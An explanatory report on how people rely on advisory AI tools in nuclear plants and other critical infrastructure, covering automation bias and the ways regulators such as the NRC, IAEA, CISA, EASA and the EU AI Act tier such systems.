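# Human reliance on advisory AI in safety-critical industrial decisions

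## What is an advisory AI system in a hazardous industry?

An advisory AI system provides output to a person, who decides what to do with it, and has no direct control over equipment. Staff at nuclear plants, chemical works and power grids use such systems to search technical records, sort alarms, diagnose faults and plan repairs. The systems provide either information support, which involves finding, filtering, summarising or analysing data without naming an action, or recommendations, which name an action or rank several. Many rules place advisory uses in a low-risk tier, usually because a person still makes the decision.

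### Document assistants in US nuclear plants

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon opened its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to all US commercial reactors. It had developed the system with three industry bodies: the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The launch followed a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, and early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors.

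NIVA began with two assistants. The Knowledge Assistant uses regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports to answer plain-language questions. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of past events at plants by meaning and context as well as by keyword, and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results.

*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a set of slides for a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission symposium, describes a proposed design that includes retrieval-augmented generation. A search model finds the passages closest in meaning to the question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Atomic Canyon trained its search models on about 53 million pages from the commission. Each answer includes citations that the user can open.

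Errors can enter at both steps. If the language model misstates a passage, a reader can see the error by opening the cited source. But if the search model misses the one record that mattered, the answer may be wrong even if every citation is accurate. It is hard to say how often either happens in NIVA. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that field-testing of an earlier Atomic Canyon system had proved it could work without "dangerous errors", but gave no error rate. Austin's slides label every screenshot as unverified output. For another EPRI tool, which answers questions about dismantling old plants, Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, reported that 80% of answers in initial testing were correct or partly correct. That tool was still a proof of concept, so the figure is weak evidence about NIVA, but it helps explain why a user would want to check the answers.

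The earlier Atomic Canyon system went into the Diablo Canyon plant in California under a 2024 agreement. The plant's owner wanted to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. Nuclearn, which sells AI to the nuclear industry, reports more than 65 US partners. One of its founders told Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear* that the firm started with document automation, repetitive risk assessments and the screening of staff reports about plant problems, and later expanded into maintenance, safety and engineering. At the utility Southern Nuclear, employees built their own assistants on Microsoft's Copilot. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, credits these assistants with thousands of documented uses and "better-informed decision-making".

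In October 2026 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations during the year, and that most had accepted. According to the article, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length, the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects that to last. IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), which covers the same article, reports his argument that nobody wants a machine making decisions that could affect operations.

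The reassurance is fair as a description of what the software can act on, but it fits the software's purpose less well. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* describes NIVA's aim as "more informed decision-making and problem-solving", and Austin's list of objectives includes decision support and safety compliance. Such a tool is worth buying only if it improves someone's decisions.

The next planned part of NIVA, a troubleshooting assistant, is closer still to operations. It would suggest possible points of failure in equipment and take staff through a problem step by step. Austin describes its use as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Since a plan names actions, the assistant would provide recommendations as well as information support. His schedule put its arrival in the second quarter of 2026. In August it was still in development, with a pilot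 due later in the year, and by early December there was no public report that the pilot had begun. EPRI already had a separate chatbot, TroubleBot, in beta for its members by March. Users type in a problem and can upload drawings and manuals. According to Czeszumska, TroubleBot returns a support/refute table with references to document and page. Engineers use this format to set out the evidence for and against each possible cause.

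### Four stages a machine can take over

The phrase "AI in operations" is too broad to distinguish these uses. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the usual finer scheme, which divides the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot, independently of the others. A plant might fully automate data collection, automate some of the analysis, and leave the rest to people. The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine performs across all four stages.

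The same paper sets out a ten-step scale for choosing and acting. At step one the computer offers no help. At step two it lists all the options, at step three it narrows them to a few, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step six it acts unless the person vetoes in time. At step ten it acts without consulting anyone. Advisory AI stops at step four. An operator who reads a number and clicks "approve" at step five is doing much the same thing as one who reads the number and types it in at step four, and their thinking may be identical. However, the software has a command path to the valve only in the first case.

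Five industrial examples show how the stages fall out in practice.

| Example | What the machine does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Gathers information, and analyses it once it starts to summarise | Interprets, chooses, acts |
| Alarm ranking | Gathers and orders signals, and analyses them if the order depends on a likely cause | Works out what is wrong, chooses, acts |
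| Fault diagnosis | Gathers and analyses | Chooses, acts |
| Recommended valve setting | Gathers, analyses and chooses | Accepts or rejects, moves the valve |
| Automatic shutdown | All four stages | Confirms that the shutdown worked |

The first three are information support and the valve setting is a recommendation. Automatic shutdown is not advisory, and at most plants it runs on fixed logic without AI. An instrument reads a pressure or temperature, a circuit compares the reading with a limit, and the plant shuts down if the reading crosses that limit. AI may eventually be used for control too. *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a partnership between Microsoft and the US Department of Energy whose aims include automating reactor control at national laboratories.

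Real products do not always fit in one row. Argonne National Laboratory has combined PRO-AID, a diagnostic program, with a language model that explains faults to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. This is diagnosis, but an explanation of a fault often leaves only one sensible action. Idaho National Laboratory's VIPER software (2024) has "recommendation" in its full name, but it also lets maintenance staff ask about a diagnosis, the confidence attached to it and the data behind it. Its developers say this kind of exchange "builds trust", which helps only where the tool deserves that trust.

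The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic that stage-and-level models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real settings. The stages are still useful for describing what a machine does, but experiments have to settle whether people are safer with help at an early stage than at a late one.

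### Distance from the controls and distance from safety

Two more terms describe an AI system's place in a plant. Operational technology is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes, including valve controllers and control-room displays. A safety function is an action or system relied on to prevent an accident or limit its harm, such as cooling a reactor after a shutdown or venting a chemical vessel before it bursts.

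Software outside operational technology can still affect a safety function. Oxford (2025), in *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations*, relays a claim by the vendor, Nuclearn, that its language model had solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant. Auxiliary feedwater carries heat away from the reactor when the normal water supply fails, which is clearly a safety function. The vendor's claim may be exaggerated, but if it is true, a model with no connection to the pump influenced what people did to it.

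AI advice can also affect safety through paperwork. US rules require a plant that wants to change its equipment or procedures to assess whether the change needs a licence amendment. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (2025) have studied using language models to speed up this assessment by interpreting the plant's technical specifications. No operator touches a control in this process, but if a model misread the specifications and nobody caught the error, a change could go ahead without the regulator's review.

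### How reliance goes wrong

Researchers have several terms for the ways people misuse a machine's output, and the terms overlap less than they seem to. Most of the examples use a cooling pump with a diagnostic assistant attached.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check other evidence too little. For example, an engineer might accept the assistant's report of a "sensor fault" without reading the gauge on the pump.

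Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error occurs when an operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a bearing's temperature climbs for a week on a trend display that anyone could open, but nobody opens it because no alert appears. A commission error occurs when an operator acts on wrong output despite available contrary evidence. For example, the assistant identifies pump B as the leaking one, and the operator shuts it down even though its flow meter reads normal.

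Over-reliance means relying on a machine more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Engineers may be right to trust an assistant on the pumps it was built for, but they over-rely on it if they trust it just as much after the plant installs a different pump model. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually been right, as when a technician opens every procedure the assistant cites in January and none by June.

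People also ignore good advice, an error that researchers often call disuse. For example, operators silence a real leak alarm after a month of false ones. A plant that eliminated automation bias by teaching its staff to distrust every screen would see more disuse and might be no safer.

Following wrong advice is a commission error only if contrary evidence was available. If an operator's only information about the pump's condition comes from the assistant, following a wrong diagnosis is not an error of judgement. A human check can therefore catch only what some other source of evidence would reveal, and the design of the work determines how much of that evidence reaches the person. EPRI's AI for ultrasonic inspection is an example. Czeszumska explains that examiners now spread their attention over large amounts of mostly harmless data, and that the AI would let them concentrate on the regions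 that need careful review. That is probably a better use of a tired examiner's attention, but a crack in a region the AI did not flag would get less human attention than before.

### What "the human decides" can mean

Defenders of advisory AI rest a good deal on the statement that the human decides. It can make at least three different claims.

In one sense, an AI system is advisory if it cannot act. This depends on its wiring and permissions, so an inspector can verify it by checking what the software connects to. Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) used this sense when it reported that the industry will not let AI "take control" of reactors.

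Another is that a named, qualified person signs for the work and is accountable if it goes wrong. This accountability depends on law and company organisation, and it can hold even if the person had no realistic chance of spotting an error. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning people from active controllers into monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. The warning is about automation that does the controlling itself, but an engineer who reviews AI summaries all day has similarly moved from doing the analysis to monitoring it.

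The remaining claim is that the person's judgement provides an independent check between the AI's output and the action. A check is independent if the person bases that judgement on evidence other than the output being checked. Reading the pump's own gauge meets this standard, but rereading the AI's summary does not. Opening a cited record is partly independent, because the record is real evidence but the AI chose which record to show. A rough test is to imagine the same plant in the same condition, with the AI's answer changed from right to wrong. If the person's decision would change with it, the check gave little protection against the AI's errors.

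In ordinary work, some of these claims can be true while others are not. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) opens with an experienced team reviewing inspection data at two in the morning, during a maintenance outage with a tight schedule. The AI's contribution is "providing confidence that the right call is being made". The team still controls the decision and will no doubt answer for it. Whether its judgement is independent depends on whether it had formed a view before it saw the AI's, a detail the article omits. If it had, its agreement with the AI is some evidence that the call is right. Otherwise, the team may be drawing its confidence from the output it is supposed to be checking.

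Keeping an advisory AI system away from the controls gives some protection. A wrong answer cannot open a valve by itself, there is time for colleagues and procedures to catch it, and the automatic shutdown works the same whatever the system wrote. The system may also improve judgement, since an engineer using keyword search misses records too. But plants buy these systems because the industry has decades of records and a shrinking workforce to read them, and checking an answer independently takes up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

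The consultancy ScottMadden takes the common view that a document-search assistant should not need the same controls as an application that influences an engineering decision. That is sensible if the search does not influence the decision, or if the engineer would catch a bad result. Both conditions concern the engineer's judgement, and a wiring diagram cannot establish either. The question for advisory AI as a whole is therefore whether a system's inability to act is enough to ensure that the person who acts judges independently.

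## How do regulators divide industrial AI uses into tiers?

Regulators sort industrial AI by how much it does without a person, how serious its failure would be, where it is connected to a plant's networks, or what part it plays in a safety function. Most schemes use one or two of these criteria. Apart from statutes such as the EU AI Act, the main schemes are plans, principles and voluntary guidance, so companies mostly learn from a tier how much scrutiny to expect. Each scheme also depends on an assumption about what people will do with the advice they receive, which is often easier to find in the scheme's definitions than in its stated reasons.

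### The US nuclear levels

Later nuclear guidance builds on a scale from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 (NUREG-2261). The plan calls the scale's levels "notional".

| Level | Who decides | Uses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional systems | No AI or autonomy |
| 1: Insight | A person, assisted by a machine | Optimisation, operational guidance or business automation that would not affect plant safety, security and control |
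| 2: Collaboration | A person, augmented by a machine | Recommendations that could affect plant safety, security and control, which a person vets and carries out |
| 3: Operation | A machine, supervised by a person | Decisions and operations that could affect plant safety, security and control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine alone | Operation, control and adaptation without reliance on human oversight |

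Advisory AI falls in Levels 1 and 2. The words "assisted" and "augmented" do little to separate them, and the practical difference is that Level 2 output could affect plant safety and Level 1 output could not. However, the Level 2 entry mentions only recommendations. A program that diagnoses a fault in a reactor cooling pump but recommends nothing would match neither level, since its output could affect safety but is not a recommendation. The NRC would presumably treat it as Level 2, since nothing higher fits. The gap suggests that whoever drew up the table did not consider that information alone could affect safety.

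At Level 2, a person vets the recommendation and carries it out, while at Level 3 the machine makes the decision. A system that acts when an operator clicks "approve" fits neither level well, because the operator decides but the machine carries out the action.

The scale leaves out conventional automation. The NRC calls a system automated if it follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and autonomous if training on data determines both when it acts and what it does. A fixed-logic shutdown system is therefore at Level 0, even though it acts directly on the reactor, while a chatbot that answers questions about procedures is at Level 1 or above.

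The NRC's one stated reason for the order of the levels is that higher autonomy means less reliance on human intervention or oversight, and so "may require greater regulatory scrutiny". This treats human involvement as a form of protection. The definition of Level 2 includes human vetting, so the scale has no separate place for a recommendation that a person approves without properly checking it.

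The plan attaches no duties to any level, leaving those to a later assessment of the NRC's rules. As a NUREG document, it could not impose them itself, because only laws, regulations, licences and orders are binding. The commission used the table as the starting point for a public meeting in September 2023, according to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*.

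### Consequence as a second axis

In September 2024 the NRC, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published a joint set of principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators use a chart with four regions to classify AI systems by their autonomy and the significance of a failure.

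| | Insight or collaboration | Operation or full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three: needs robust verification of any output | Region four: the AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm if it fails |
| **Failure would have minimal or no effect** | Region one: may have more flexibility in deployment | Region two: needs upkeep so that performance does not degrade |

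The left-hand column merges the NRC's Levels 1 and 2, so systems that offer insights and systems that make recommendations count as equally autonomous. A document assistant and a program that suggests valve settings belong in different regions only if one's failure would be more serious than the other's. The cooling-pump diagnosis therefore belongs in region three whether or not it recommends an action. The regulators' examples for that region are systems that help people design or maintain safety systems.

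The regulators separate the columns because people have less time to respond to a fault as autonomy grows. In region three, someone can verify an output before anyone acts on it, while in region four a person might be able to verify it in principle, but too slowly to help. This reasoning is more careful than the NRC's earlier reasoning because it depends on whether a check can actually happen, and the regulators ask for the check as well as assuming it. In region three, they worry about an "unrevealed error" that nobody catches in the extra time. They also warn that AI used at several reactors could fail in the same way at all of them, a concern that would apply to an assistant available to every US plant.

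Placing a system on the chart can be difficult because its effects on safety may be indirect. The CNSC, ONR and NRC describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data for a plant's turbine and identifies maintenance the plant could cut. The turbine is not a safety system, but less maintenance could mean more spurious turbine trips, each followed by a reactor trip that places a demand on the reactor's safety systems. The AI could therefore raise the risk without being connected to the reactor, because people act on its analysis. The regulators use this example in their discussion of low-consequence systems to warn that ordinary engineering practice may miss such effects.

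One suggestion for deciding a tool's safety class is to ask whether it could introduce a fault into the software, whether it could miss an existing fault, and whether someone could verify its output by other means. The last question is close to asking whether an independent check exists.

The regulators discuss human behavior at some length, but in a chapter on human factors that is separate from the chart. Reactor operators learn to trust their control-panel readings because the instruments are predictable and can be compared with one another. Many AI systems give users little insight into how an output was produced, so people may second-guess everything or trust the system completely. If they trust it completely, "human verification is effectively bypassed" and the person is no longer a backup. The suggested remedies include training, conventional software as a guardrail, and alarms that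 show when the AI's performance is doubtful. Neither user behavior nor these remedies change a system's region on the chart, so a region three tool stays there whether its users check everything or have stopped checking.

The three regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's acceptance of a use would not commit the others to accepting it. An operator who wanted AI decision support in a control room would find no specific standard for it. The regulators would expect the operator to identify the closest existing standards, such as those for control rooms and software safety, and to address anything those standards don't cover.

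### What nuclear bodies have added since

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the NRC's levels as its point of reference in September 2025, in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. It also describes three degrees of oversight. A person may take part in each decision ("in the loop"), monitor the machine and step in when needed ("on the loop"), or have little or no role ("out of the loop"). Advisory AI keeps a person in the loop by definition, but the IAEA adds, as the NRC's table does not, that a person who is supposed to be a backstop and accepts every recommendation is "not serving their function as a backstop". The agency therefore advises developers to consider the user's performance when they evaluate the AI's.

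The IAEA suggests that regulators set stricter requirements for high-risk AI systems and lighter ones for systems that affect safety less directly. The high-risk group may include systems involved in "critical decision making" as well as control. That wording could cover advisory systems, so a system that doesn't control equipment is not necessarily low-risk.

The IAEA also presents advice as a possible stage on the way to autonomy. A plant could first run a system that only makes recommendations alongside normal operations, then let it act under supervision, and eventually remove the supervision if it performs well. The agency asks for metrics at each stage. The choice of metric would matter, because operators might accept advice often either when a system is accurate or when they have stopped checking a poor one. The publication does not represent a consensus of member states, and the IAEA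 is leaving the safety and security of AI to a separate publication.

In the United States, the assessment foreseen in the 2023 plan appeared in October 2024. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and according to the NRC, it found the framework generally sufficient for AI. Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the commission, was a little more cautious. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that matters get "more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable enough to meet the regulations.

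In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) listed eight categories of potential gap. One is "implied manual actions", presumably rules written on the assumption that a person performs the task. Another includes training and human factors. His working group considered nine options, and the four it liked least included new rulemaking and making no changes. It preferred guidance, in forms ranging from a desk guide for staff to one regulatory guide for all AI. Dennis observed that the lack of guidance makes it hard for applicants and reviewers to judge whether an application is complete.

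The NRC has tried out such a review on a mock application for AI in a safety role. Argonne National Laboratory prepared the application, and Sandia National Laboratories prepared the evaluation framework (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The team presented a draft report in March 2026.

A newer NRC approach grades advice more finely, though only for condition monitoring, which uses sensor data and models to assess the health of equipment. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists four factors that inform how much scrutiny a system needs:

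- the safety significance of the equipment
- the function of the monitoring, which can be descriptive, diagnostic or predictive
- the significance of a failure, such as a malfunction or an incorrect action
- the maturity of the technology

The second factor is unusual because it distinguishes between kinds of information. A program that displays a pump's vibration, one that identifies a worn bearing, and one that predicts when the bearing will fail could each receive a different level of scrutiny, even on the same pump.

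The list of functions does not include recommending an action, but vendors may offer that. At the same meeting, the diagnostics company Metroscope proposed an AI-assisted layer that would recommend what to do, when and why. Iyengar also reported work on monitoring check valves as an alternative to testing them every quarter. If a plant made that change, the monitoring would not only inform people but also replace a physical test that might have shown the monitoring to be wrong. The NRC called the meeting to gather information for future research and guidance, according to its summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026).

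Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw significant potential value in AI for real-time plant monitoring. But they concluded that for uses with higher safety consequences, explainability (being able to follow the AI's reasoning) is not enough to justify relying on it, the American Nuclear Society reports in *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

Two changes at the NRC may confuse readers looking for the current tiers. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, covers the agency's own use of AI and is not a revision of the 2023 plan, despite its title. And since an executive order of 29 September 2026, the commission has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, on its web pages. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two terms refer to the same technologies, so a page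 about SI in nuclear plants may describe a tool as ordinary as document search.

### Uses by network level

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for all critical infrastructure. It arranges AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common description of an industrial site's networks as layers, from the devices that touch the physical process up to the office computers.

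Level 0 consists of sensors, actuators and other field devices, which supply data for training AI models or spotting deviations. Level 1 consists of local controllers, some of which run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. Level 2 supervises a single process or production line, where AI can look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. Level 3 supervises a whole site or region, where AI can predict when equipment will need maintenance and make recommendations to support operators' decisions. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where companies may use language models and AI agents to improve work processes, and may analyse plant data to look for threats or support decisions about resilience.

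The table shows where uses tend to occur but doesn't permit or require anything at a given level. A use's level is also a poor guide to how much it influences people. A model in a Level 1 controller can act without human involvement, while the uses at Levels 2 and 3 are mostly advisory. A language model at Level 4, working from exported data, can still affect a safety function through the engineers who read its output. Keeping the AI far from the controls on the network mainly helps stop an attacker from reaching them through it, which is a large part of the agencies' concern.

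CISA and its partners make the guidance's firmest statement in a separate table of risks, where they say AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. They say this because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and because it can invent plausible falsehoods, which would give operators incorrect information. One effect they list is unsafe operating conditions caused by false information reaching decision-makers.

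Read literally, the statement is compatible with the Level 3 entry on supporting operators, since an operator who receives a recommendation still makes the decision. But the reason about falsehoods also applies to advice. A false answer given to an operator causes harm by misleading the operator, whether the company describes the model as making the decision or supporting it. The agencies do not extend the restriction to advice. They may have had different technologies in mind, since they expect predictive models at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly on the business networks.

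The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, which almost exactly describes an omission error. Staff may also lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and false alarms may distract operators and lead to further mistakes. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output independently against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also recommend clear operating procedures and outputs that document how the AI reached them.

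CISA suggests putting recommendations from "more passive" AI systems through the plant's existing process for managing changes. It urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies thus treat advice as the safer use because it leaves more time to catch a mistake, and the nuclear regulators reason in much the same way.

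The agencies give the example of an AI system that predicts the failure of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. They include reliable detection among the requirements, but the only risk they list is that the plant might replace equipment too early. They leave out the risk that the AI passes a failing generator as healthy, although the warning about over-reliance describes exactly this case.

### Safety functions and aircraft

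Engineers who certify safety equipment tend to start with whether the AI is part of a safety function. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, sorts AI uses on this basis. At usage level A, the AI runs inside a safety-related system. At level B, engineers use it only as a tool to develop such a system. The report splits both levels by whether the AI makes automated decisions possible. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the safety function because designers have separated the two well enough. The report combines these levels with three classes of AI technology, which differ in how far existing safety standards can be applied to them.

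Much advisory AI in a plant would be at level C. The turbine-maintenance system is a good example, because reducing maintenance could lead to more demands on reactor protection. But the level does not measure how strongly the advice influences the person. A technical report of this kind imposes no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which is meant to set them.

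The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how people and AI share the work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming, and Level 3 is advanced automation. Level 1A helps a person gather or analyse information, while Level 1B supports the person's choice of action. This split follows the stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues and closely matches the difference between information support and a recommendation. At Level 2 the AI also does some of the work, cooperating with a person at 2A and collaborating more closely and equally at 2B. At Level 3 it decides and acts, with human supervision at 3A and without it at 3B.

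EASA also considers how critical the function is, so AI that assists with an important task can still face demanding requirements. The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal material for Levels 1 and 2. EASA's scale comes closer than the others to grading influence on the person, because it separates help with understanding from help with choosing. But it grades the type of help, not its effect, so a diagnosis with only one sensible response would count as Level 1A, even though it might settle the pilot's decision as firmly as a recommendation would.

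### One tool under several schemes

Suppose a utility uses a language model on its business network to analyze maintenance records, and the model outputs a diagnosis that an auxiliary feedwater pump probably has a worn bearing, without recommending an action. This use falls between Levels 1 and 2 on the NRC's scale. Under the three-country principles it is in region three, because a mistake could leave the reactor without a way to remove heat. It would be at Level 4 in CISA's table, far from the equipment, and at usage level C in ISO/IEC TR 5469. EASA's reasoning, applied to a power plant, would make it Level 1A.

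The tool therefore looks sensitive under some schemes and remote under others. If the engineer who reads its reports stopped inspecting the pump, the risk would rise, but the tool's tier would not change under any scheme.

| Scheme | Autonomy | Consequence | Network location | Role in a safety function | Influence on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC levels | Yes | Partly, between Levels 1 and 2 | No | No | No; Level 2 assumes that a person vets the advice |
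| CNSC, ONR and NRC regions | Yes | Yes | No | Indirectly, through consequence | No, but the regulators warn of complacency |
| IAEA considerations | Yes, using the NRC's levels | Yes | No | Indirectly, through consequence | No, but the user's performance counts in evaluation |
| Condition-monitoring factors described by Iyengar | No | Yes | No | Partly, through the equipment's safety significance | Partly, by type of information |
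| CISA table of uses | No | No | Yes | No | No, but the agencies warn of over-reliance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Partly, within levels A and B | No | No | Yes | No |
| EASA levels | Yes | Yes, as a separate factor | No | No | Partly, by type of help |

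## When does the law treat an AI output as not influencing a decision?

The EU AI Act of 2024 exempts some AI systems from its strictest duties if they do not materially influence a decision. A company can claim the exemption without anyone measuring that influence if the system's intended task is one of four kinds, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a person's assessment. A tool that ranks or evaluates will usually not qualify, even if a person makes the final decision. But many industrial advisory tools may not need the exemption. For critical infrastructure, the strict duties apply only to AI that serves as a "safety component", and under the European Commission's draft interpretation, many tools that only inform operators are not safety components.

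### Safety components in critical infrastructure

An AI system can become high-risk under the Act in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that need a safety assessment by an outside body, which can include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex lists AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems are legal, but the company that supplies one (the provider) must meet requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters, and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) also has duties.

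The most detailed account of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on them closed on 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It appears not to have done so by early December.

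Under the draft, point 2 applies only if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. It does not apply to nuclear energy production, which other EU law covers, although it could apply to AI in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Chemical works are not on the list. An advisory tool at a nuclear plant or chemical works would therefore mostly have to qualify through Article 6(1).

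Under the Act, a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure endangers property or people's health and safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, clarified that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. The amendment also added two paragraphs on safety components to Article 6, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is.

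In its chapter on regulated products, the European Commission counts both false negatives and false positives as failures under the failure test. It gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although the software's purpose is to save energy, it is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

The chapter on critical infrastructure is narrower, because it counts a system as a safety component only if the system performs one of six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations or a need for maintenance. All six require a direct connection to physical harm or to the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" are not safety components.

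That list omits the failure test. The omission is hard to reconcile with the July amendment, which came after the draft and makes a dangerous failure sufficient by itself. A court could well follow the amended Act over the draft, so a provider would be unwise to assume that an informational tool is exempt from the high-risk rules.

### The Commission's examples for water, gas and electricity

The draft applies the safety-component test to specific tools, most of which only inform people.

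| Sector | What the AI does | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Senses pressure in a water network | Yes | Fits the definition of a safety component |
| Water | Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes | Fits the definition of a safety component |
| Gas | Predicts when pipelines will need maintenance | No | Does not directly control safety functions, and existing safety systems still work independently |
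| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown | Yes | None beyond the description |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies for a human operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decision-making |
| Electricity | Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and not essential for safe operation |
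| Electricity | Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link between the system and potential harm |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. Both examine data from a working grid and pass what they find to a person. The high-risk one supports decisions about critical functions, but an operator using the other to check anomalies on a live grid may be making those decisions too. The gas example is also puzzling, because detecting worn parts that need replacing is one of the six safety functions. The independent safety systems probably explain the difference, since the Commission tells providers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

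For the outage warning, the Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. That is true, but this reasoning leaves out the case where the system gives no warning and the operators, who have come to expect one, do nothing. This would be an omission error, and the Commission counts a false negative as a failure in the chapter on products.

In the forecasting example, the Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead people inside and outside the company, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still finds no direct link to harm, apparently because someone has to act on the forecast first. Yet one of the road-traffic examples it classifies as high-risk is a translation tool that helps control-centre staff and drivers understand each other. That tool also affects safety only through what people do with its output.

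### Four tasks that qualify for the exemption

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3). According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, this applies if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The provider can rely on any one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

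- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use.

A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption.

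One of the Act's explanatory recitals describes a system without material influence as one that has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. A provider could test for this by comparing people's decisions with and without the system, but is not required to. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that meeting one condition is enough, and that the provider need not separately assess any remaining risk. The provider judges its own system, documents the assessment before the system goes on sale, and registers the system in an EU database. The July amendment simplified registration but still requires it.

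The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders is a procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful", scoring them or ranking them is not. Flagging contradictions in a finished piece of work can count as improving it, but proposing a substantially different solution cannot. Searching, indexing and supplying general background are preparatory, but a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" is not, because it plays a decisive role in the decision.

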